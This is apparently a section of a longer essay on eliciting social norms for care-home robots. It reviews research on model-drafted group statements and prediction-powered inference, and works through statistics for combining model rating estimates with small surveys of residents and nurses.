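The best evidence that people can work with drafts written by a model comes from politics. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) sought to summarize many people's opinions in a few statements that represent them proportionally. They asked 100 US residents, recruited through Prolific, to write about abortion policy. GPT-4o then drafted statements and predicted how each participant would rate them. When it predicted people's ratings of sample statements, it was off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

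The program built a list of five statements, each meant to represent 20 people. It looked for a statement that 20 participants would all rate highly, set those people aside, and repeated this with the rest. The goal was to leave no large group out. The list would fail if 20 or more people would all rate some other statement "excellent" but each rated their assigned statement lower. The same rule applies to the other levels of the scale.

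A fresh sample of 100 US residents then rated the statements. Fish and colleagues assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the overall ratings. Of the 100, 84 felt that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for a list that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt, so the more elaborate method added only a little on this measure. Matching people to statements in this way also raised both figures. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), applied the approach to proposals for improving cities and to drug reviews.

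For a care home, the most useful part is the check that Fish and colleagues recommend when the stakes are high. Participants would vote on each other's statements as well as the model's, and they would adopt the model's list only if no participant's statement revealed a large group that the list had left out. Residents could then catch an omission even if the model's predictions were poor.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used a model to write one statement for a whole group. In their system, the "Habermas machine", people first write their opinions in private. One language model then drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines these predictions and shows the group the highest-ranked drafts. People rank these and write critiques of the winner,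 which the system uses to revise it. The experiments involved 5,734 UK adults, usually in groups of about five, who knew that an algorithm wrote the statements.

In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member also wrote a statement, with a bonus for writing one the others preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest margin over writers who had some training but weren't professional mediators.

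The results on criticism matter more for robot norms. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in about two-thirds of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had put effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them in only some of the revisions. People ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher. Critiques also gave minorities more influence. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of about 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

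Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process but didn't change when people only read and rated each other's opinions. The researchers saw a similar rise in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population. Part of the shift was toward the majority's view, but this part was no larger in groups that had seen more statements leaning toward that view, which suggests it wasn't due to anchoring.

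Such a process might serve some residents less well. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that the predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who struggle to express their views, which could include residents who have had a stroke. Participants also never talked to each other. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation, which seems especially important for residents who eat lunch together every day.

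In both projects, people wrote down their own views before the model drafted anything. The results therefore support having residents and staff make their lists first, but they don't show that people would do as well starting from a model's draft.

### A robot that uses people's explanations

The closest work on robots corrects a model's ratings instead of its list of norms. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) used 3,000 simulated household scenes, each with one of three robots. People rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate nine actions, such as vacuuming or carrying warm food, were in a scene, and explained their ratings. The paper reports 9,238 annotators and an average of 3.08 per scene. Multiplying that average by 3,000 scenes gives almost the same total, so the figure may count each time someone rated a scene, not the number of different people.

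GRACE first predicts whether people would agree about a scene. If so, it uses the language model's rating. If not, it adjusts the rating using a person's explanation, for example that a child is near the robot. The system receives explanations in seven categories, including safety, crowding and whether people are busy.

GPT-4o's ratings had a typical error of 1.37 points (a root mean square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight), and GRACE's had 1.10. But explanations account for only part of the improvement. On the ratings that came with usable explanations, a similar system trained on people's ratings alone had an error of 1.21, and adding explanations reduced it to 1.09. The choice of language model for the first estimate also hardly mattered. With explanations, the error was 1.08 or 1.09 for all five models, including one whose uncorrected error was 1.59, so most of the useful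 information seems to have come from people.

GRACE was much worse at identifying when to ask people. On the 3,000 scenes, its best predictions of whether people would agree were right 56% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. Human evaluators scored 45%, so the task is hard for people too. A care home shouldn't rely on a system like this to decide which rules residents need to discuss. Doğan and colleagues had not yet tried GRACE on a working robot.

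### How much the design helps with the three objections

The design helps most with local norms that would otherwise be missed, provided that people at the site make their own lists. They can add rules that only their home has, and use the draft to recall norms they forgot to mention. The design helps little with norms that people can't put into words, which still require fieldwork.

This procedure partly answers the objection about uniformity. When residents and staff disagree sharply about knocking, the example rule in step 6 sends the question to a meeting. But if 100 homes use the same model, they will all start from similar lists. They may then all discuss door-knocking and miss the television channel, unless someone adds it.

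Rating drafts also gives people some say, but how much depends on whether their answers can change the robot. Agnew and colleagues' standard of inclusion requires participants to help set the agenda, which people who only score a finished list don't do. Residents who list norms first, reject drafts and discuss the disputed ones come much closer to meeting that standard.

The procedure becomes a formality when the people rating the norms won't live or work with the robot, when the manager can ignore their ratings without giving a reason, or when the list is too long for anyone to finish. The home can check its records for some of these problems. If participants accept all 60 drafted norms, add none and reject the planted mistakes, the draft may be good. If they also accept the mistakes, the home still doesn't know what its residents and staff want.

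## Combining model estimates with a small human sample

Once the list of norms is ready, the cost of the survey depends on how many residents and staff must rate each norm. An average of ten ratings and a model's estimate are both rough, but their errors have different sources, so combining them can be more accurate than using either alone. The right way to combine them depends on whether the designer wants an average over many norms or the rating of a single norm. The wrong method can return exactly the average of the human ratings, with no improvement from the model's estimate.

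### Correcting an average over many items

Suppose a manufacturer wants to know how residents would rate its robot's behavior overall, averaged over 1,000 situations from the robot's logs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method for problems like this. The model estimates a rating for all 1,000 situations, and the manufacturer averages the estimates. Residents then rate another 50 situations, drawn at random from the same logs. The manufacturer works out how far the model was from the residents on those 50, on average, and subtracts that error:

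$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model's estimate, the $\tilde{X}_i$ are the $N$ situations without human ratings, the $X_i$ are the $n$ situations that people rated, and the $Y_i$ are their ratings. If the model's estimates average 5.4 over the 1,000 situations and average 0.6 above people's ratings on the 50, the corrected average is 4.8.

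The variance of the corrected average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{f-Y}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma_{f-Y}^2$ is the variance of the model's errors and $\sigma_f^2$ the variance of its estimates. Without the model, the variance would be $\sigma_Y^2/n$, the variance of the human ratings divided by $n$. The method therefore helps when the model's errors vary much less than the ratings do.

Suppose the residents' ratings and the model's estimates both vary between situations with a standard deviation of 2, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. The average from the 50 rated situations alone would have a standard error of 0.28. Adding the model's estimates lowers this to 0.13, which would take about 240 rated situations without the model. This assumes that enough residents rate each situation to make its average rating reliable. If only one resident rates each, individual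 differences add noise that the model can't predict, and combining the 50 ratings with the model's estimates is only as precise as using about 83 rated situations without the model.

This method can work even if the model is inaccurate. If the model's estimates were always exactly three points too high, the correction would subtract those three points. But the rated situations have to be a random sample, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the human data used to correct them. If an engineer kept adjusting the prompt until the model matched the 50 human ratings, its estimates would be more accurate for those 50 situations than for the other 1,000, and the correction would be too small.

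Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the estimator to the difference estimator in survey sampling, so the basic idea is much older than language models. A manufacturer could use the estimator to compare two versions of a robot overall, but not to learn which situations the residents objected to.

### Why a constant estimate cancels out

Designers more often need the rating of one item, such as entering a bedroom without knocking. The average is now over people instead of situations, and a model that estimates the average rating gives the same number, $m$, for every person. Putting $m$ into the formula gives

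$$m - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m - Y_i) = \bar{Y}$$

which is just the average human rating. The model's estimate has cancelled out, and this happens even if the estimate was perfect.

For one item, the method helps only if the model makes different predictions for different people and those predictions follow their real answers. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, work out by how much. If simulated answers are practically free and the designer gives them the best possible weight, the variance is usually

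$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of people's ratings and $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across people. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the respondents. Saving half of them takes a correlation of 0.71.

A model helps only if it predicts differences between people that the designer can't read off a staff list. Residents and staff, for example, disagree sharply about knocking. If half the people are residents who average 2, half are staff who average 8, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2, a model that predicted only the two group averages would reduce the number of respondents needed by 69%. But the staff list already separates the two groups, so the designer could get the same reduction without a model by surveying them separately and combining their averages in the right proportions.

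Models often fail to predict individual people's answers. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) found that they predicted differences between items but not between people. When predictions are weak, the original correction can be worse than using the human answers alone, so *PPI++* (2023) added a weight that can reduce the model's contribution to zero. Ye and Yoganarasimhan studied two large surveys and found that the best weight was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one and 40 of 133 in the other.

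### Mixing human and simulated participants

In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) apply prediction-powered inference to whole studies. They treat human answers as the standard and simulated answers as observations that may or may not be informative. They also show how to choose the mix of human participants and cheaper model predictions for a given budget.

The gains so far are small. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that Broska's team added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data was as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, so it took nearly 80 simulated decisions to match one human decision. By the formula above, a gain of that size implies a correlation of only about a third. Hullman and colleagues also cite Krsteski and colleagues, who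 found that simulated answers to two large social surveys raised the effective size of a 100-person sample by up to 14%. For a care home that surveys 40 people, a 13% gain is equivalent to surveying about five more.

Better models may improve on this, but people are only predictable up to a point. Hullman and colleagues point out that the same person often answers the same question differently on different occasions. They also ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to correct the model might do just as well with those answers alone. For most robot surveys, the researcher probably would. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric analysis, describes simulated participants as amplifying human ones, which is right in principle but too strong a word for 13%.

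### A weighted average for a single item

A designer who has one estimate for one item can still use it, at the price of trusting the model somewhat. The usual approach in statistics is to average the two numbers and give more weight to the more reliable one. Let $\bar{y}$ be the average rating from $n$ people, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of individual ratings, $\hat{m}$ the model's estimate, and $\tau$ the typical size of the model's error on items of this kind. The combined estimate is

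$$\hat{\mu} = w\,\bar{y} + (1-w)\,\hat{m}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

The weight on people's answers, $w$, is close to 1 when the model's errors are large. It falls when only a few people have answered, so the estimate relies more on the model.

The American norm ratings imply a $\sigma$ of about 2 and, for GPT-4.5, a $\tau$ of about 0.8. With ten raters, $\sigma^2/n$ is 0.4 and $\tau^2$ is 0.64, so the weight on the human average is 0.64/1.04, or about 0.62. If ten residents' ratings average 3.0 and the model estimates 5.0, the combined estimate is about 3.8.

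When the model's errors are centered on zero and unrelated to the raters', the combined estimate is as accurate as an average from

$$n + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2} = 10 + 6.25 \approx 16$$

raters. The second term is the model's respondent equivalent, and it stays the same however many people answer. The model therefore matters a lot when the designer has ten raters and very little when there are 100. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) values models in much the same way, by the amount of human data they replace.

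In a small community, the human average should have more weight than the formula gives it. If a ward has 40 nurses and all 40 answer, there is no sampling error, and the model's estimate adds no information about their answers. If ten of the 40 answer, the sampling variance is about a quarter smaller than in a large population, and the weight on their average rises from 0.62 to 0.68.

The weighted average also lacks the protection that prediction-powered inference offers. In the example, including the model's estimate raised the residents' rating from 3.0 to 3.8, and a slightly higher estimate would have raised it past a cut-off of 4. The robot would then enter without knocking, although the ten residents who answered were mostly against it. This would be a sensible correction for a small sample only if $\tau$ is right; otherwise it would be a mistake.

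### When the model is wrong about robots

The value of 0.8 for $\tau$ comes from norms for people, and a model that doesn't distinguish robots from people could be wrong in the same direction on every robot item. The next table shows how adding a constant shift to the model's errors affects the combined estimate with ten raters if the designer keeps using a weight of 0.62. The errors still vary by 0.8 from item to item, but around that shift instead of around zero.

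| Shift in the model's estimates on all robot items | Ten raters plus the model are as accurate as |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 16 raters |
| 0.5 points | 14 raters |
| 0.9 points | 11 raters |
| 1.5 points | 7 raters |
| 2.0 points | 5 raters |

If the shift is more than about one point, the designer would do better to ignore the model. That is a realistic possibility, because the economic games gave a shift of 0.9 on a crude conversion of scales. At 0.9, the model adds about as much information as one rater, instead of six.

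A high correlation between model and human ratings does not mean that the ratings match. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models with 940 people who judged 60 situations. The models' ratings were highly correlated with the people's averages, but there were clear gaps in 52 of the 60 situations.

The remedy is to measure the model's errors where the robot will work. The designer draws a random set of items from the robot's own list, has people in that setting rate them, and calculates the difference between the model's estimate and the human average for each one. The average difference, $\hat{b}$, is the shift. The spread of the differences, $s_d$, includes noise from the small number of raters, which the designer subtracts:

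$$\hat{\tau}^2 = s_d^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The designer then subtracts $\hat{b}$ from all the model's estimates and uses the new $\hat{\tau}$ in the weight. This subtraction is the same correction as in prediction-powered inference, but here it is applied to estimates for single items.

Suppose nurses rate 40 random items, ten nurses to an item. The model is 1.5 points too high on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.1. Then $\hat{\tau}^2$ is 1.21 − 0.40 = 0.81, so $\hat{\tau}$ is 0.9. Correcting for the average shift makes the model's estimate for one of the other items as informative as ratings from nearly five nurses, up from 1.3, even after allowing for some uncertainty about the shift. That is a large improvement for 400 ratings, especially if the list has hundreds of other items.

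Even 40 items give only a rough estimate of $\tau$, and in this example the true value could easily be 0.7 or 1.1. The designer should also spread the items over many nurses. If the same ten rated all 40 and happened to be lenient, the correction would build their leniency into every estimate.

The set of items to check has to be random because good results on one kind of item don't carry over reliably to another. Hullman and colleagues make this argument about behavioral research, where people often validate a model on some tasks and then use it on related ones. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) makes the same argument and recommends calibrating on a small sample of items that both people and the model have answered. A designer who checked only corridor items would learn little about bedrooms. Checking only the items that staff found interesting would also be unsafe,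 since people are likely to disagree about those.

### How psycholinguists check model ratings

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, already collect model ratings on a large scale and compare them with human ones. In their field, "norms" means average ratings of words or phrases, such as how familiar a word is, not standards for how people should behave. But the practical problem is similar, because researchers want ratings for far more items than they can ask people about.

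The human ratings used to check a model's estimates can come from fairly few people per item. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, had at least ten people rate each of 448 sentences for how strongly a word in it evoked each sense or body part, then averaged the ratings. Context mattered because a wooden table and a data table call up different experiences. GPT-4's ratings agreed reasonably well with the averages.

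Model ratings can agree well with human ratings overall but less well for one kind of item. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had three GPT models rate 687 metaphors in English and Italian. The models' familiarity ratings followed people's fairly closely, but less so for metaphors that depend heavily on the senses or the body. A robot designer might expect similarly weaker agreement on items about how close a robot should come to a person.

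Mangiaterra and colleagues also tested whether the models' ratings predicted how quickly people responded to a metaphor and how strongly their brains reacted. The models' ratings did about as well as human ratings. Robot designers could similarly test whether nurses press the stop button more often when the robot does something with a low estimated rating, as would be expected if the estimates are good.

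Human ratings can also improve a model's estimates for items that nobody has rated. *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* (Green, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spanish study by Sendín and colleagues of the age at which people learn words. GPT-4o's estimates correlated at 0.75 with human ratings. Fine-tuning on ratings of 2,000 words raised the correlation to 0.85, about as high as the correlation between different human studies. Green and colleagues found that fine-tuning also helped in English, though the model was already useful without it. A robot manufacturer with many customers might have 2,000 rated items, though a single hospital won't.

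For their own comparison, Green and colleagues collected 790,024 human estimates and tested GPT-4o before releasing them, so the model couldn't have learned the answers from the web. Robot designers should take the same precaution, but copying the study's method of screening submissions would be dangerous. The researchers rejected more than half of the submissions from online workers, treating a low correlation with older ratings as a sign of careless work. That is reasonable for estimates of the age at which people learn to read "cat". In a survey of norms, the same rule could exclude night nurses because they disagree with day nurses.

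### Hybrid crowds

Some researchers pool answers from people and models. Abels and Lenaerts (2025) did this in *Wisdom from Diversity*, where people and models rated how likely news headlines were to be real. Some headlines were genuine. In others, the researchers had swapped the groups being compared, so that a headline saying men were more likely than women to feel better off now said women were more likely than men to feel that way.

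Individual models were more accurate than individual people, at 61% against 55%. Pooling people's answers raised their accuracy to 61.1%, and pooling the models' answers raised theirs to 65.2%. People gained more because their mistakes differed more from one another's. On a measure of similarity where 1 means that two members of a group are right and wrong about the same headlines, people averaged 0.387 and models 0.855.

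The results for mixed groups depended on how the researchers combined the answers. Simply averaging everyone's answers gave an accuracy between the people's and the models'. When Abels and Lenaerts chose only models with high scores on a general knowledge test and added randomly chosen people, the mixed group beat those models alone. The best method gave more weight to the members who had done well on each type of headline. In groups that included people, this method also reduced bias about gender and ethnicity to a level that was no longer statistically significant.

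A designer shouldn't add five models to a panel of ten nurses and treat the result as 15 independent opinions. The models will tend to make the same errors, and a simple average would give them a third of the weight.

The more successful method is hard to transfer to norms. A headline is either genuine or altered, so the researchers could tell who was right. A designer can check judgments about norms only against a larger survey of the people concerned. The designer could try a modest version of the method by estimating $\tau$ separately for corridors and bedrooms, then giving the model less weight where its errors are larger. With 20 check items for each, those estimates would be very rough.

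### Spending a fixed survey budget

Most surveys ask the same number of people about every item, which wastes answers on easy ones. Ye and Yoganarasimhan derive a better rule for the number of people to ask about question $q$:

$$n_q \propto \sqrt{\frac{v_q A_q}{c_q}}$$

Here $v_q$ is the question's importance, $c_q$ is the cost of one answer, and $A_q$ is the variance that remains after making the best use of the model's predictions. A question with four times as much remaining variance gets twice as many people. The researchers tested the rule on a set of behavioral economics questions and on an American election survey. It cut the average squared error by 11.4% and 10.5%, respectively, compared with an ordinary survey that spread people evenly across questions and used no model. Most of the gain came from moving people between questions, since correcting with the model cut the error by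 only 3.6% and 1.5% when people were spread evenly.

A hospital with its first robot can't apply the rule directly, because Ye and Yoganarasimhan used past surveys to predict which questions would be difficult. The rule also minimizes average error, while a robot with a cut-off needs each action placed on the correct side of it, so half a point of error doesn't matter for an action that everyone hates.

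Suppose a ward has 40 nurses and a list of 210 items, and each nurse will give ten minutes. At ten seconds per rating, that makes 60 ratings each and 2,400 in total. The ward could spend them like this:

| Items | Number of items | Nurses per item | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious consequences, or specific to this ward | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Random check of the model, from the other 180 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
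| Close to the cut-off after correction | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| The rest | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The designer asks everyone about the first 30 items and doesn't use the model for them. They include anything that could hurt or humiliate a patient, and any rule that the nurses added to the model's draft. These items get half of the budget, although they make up only a seventh of the list, because a wrong answer on them does the most damage.

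The nurses rate the 40 check items in the same sitting, and the designer uses the results to correct the model's estimates for the remaining items. If the error is about 0.9 points, as in the earlier example, an item with a corrected estimate of 4.5 has roughly a 30% chance of belonging below a cut-off of 4. For an item at 6.0, the chance is under 2%, or somewhat more if the model occasionally makes very large errors. The nurses therefore rate the 40 items closest to the cut-off in a second round, and the designer combines their ratings with the corrected estimates.

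The last 100 items have only corrected estimates, so the robot's table should mark them as unrated. The check can't guarantee these estimates, because even if the model put all 40 check items on the correct side of the cut-off, its true error rate on such items could be as high as 7%.

The designer should decide before the first round which results would lead to a full survey. For this ward, reasonable triggers would be:

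- $\hat{\tau}$ is above 1.4 after the correction. The model is then worth fewer than two nurses per item.
- For more than two of the 40 check items, the corrected estimate is on one side of the cut-off and the nurses' average is at least a point beyond it on the other.
- The shift differs by more than a point between kinds of item, such as lifts and patients' rooms, so that one correction can't fit both.
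- Ratings of several check items fall into two clusters, as they would if day and night staff wanted opposite things. The average is then the wrong thing to estimate, and the full survey should record each nurse's shift.

The thresholds are a matter of judgment, and a ward with frail patients might want stricter ones. In a full survey, all 40 nurses would rate all 210 items, which would take each of them 35 minutes instead of ten. The method therefore saves less than 17 hours of nurses' time, and the analyst's work offsets some of that. For a single ward, it may well be simpler to ask the nurses for the extra 25 minutes. The method makes more sense for a hospital group with 50 wards or a list of thousands of items, provided that each new kind of ward gets its own random check.
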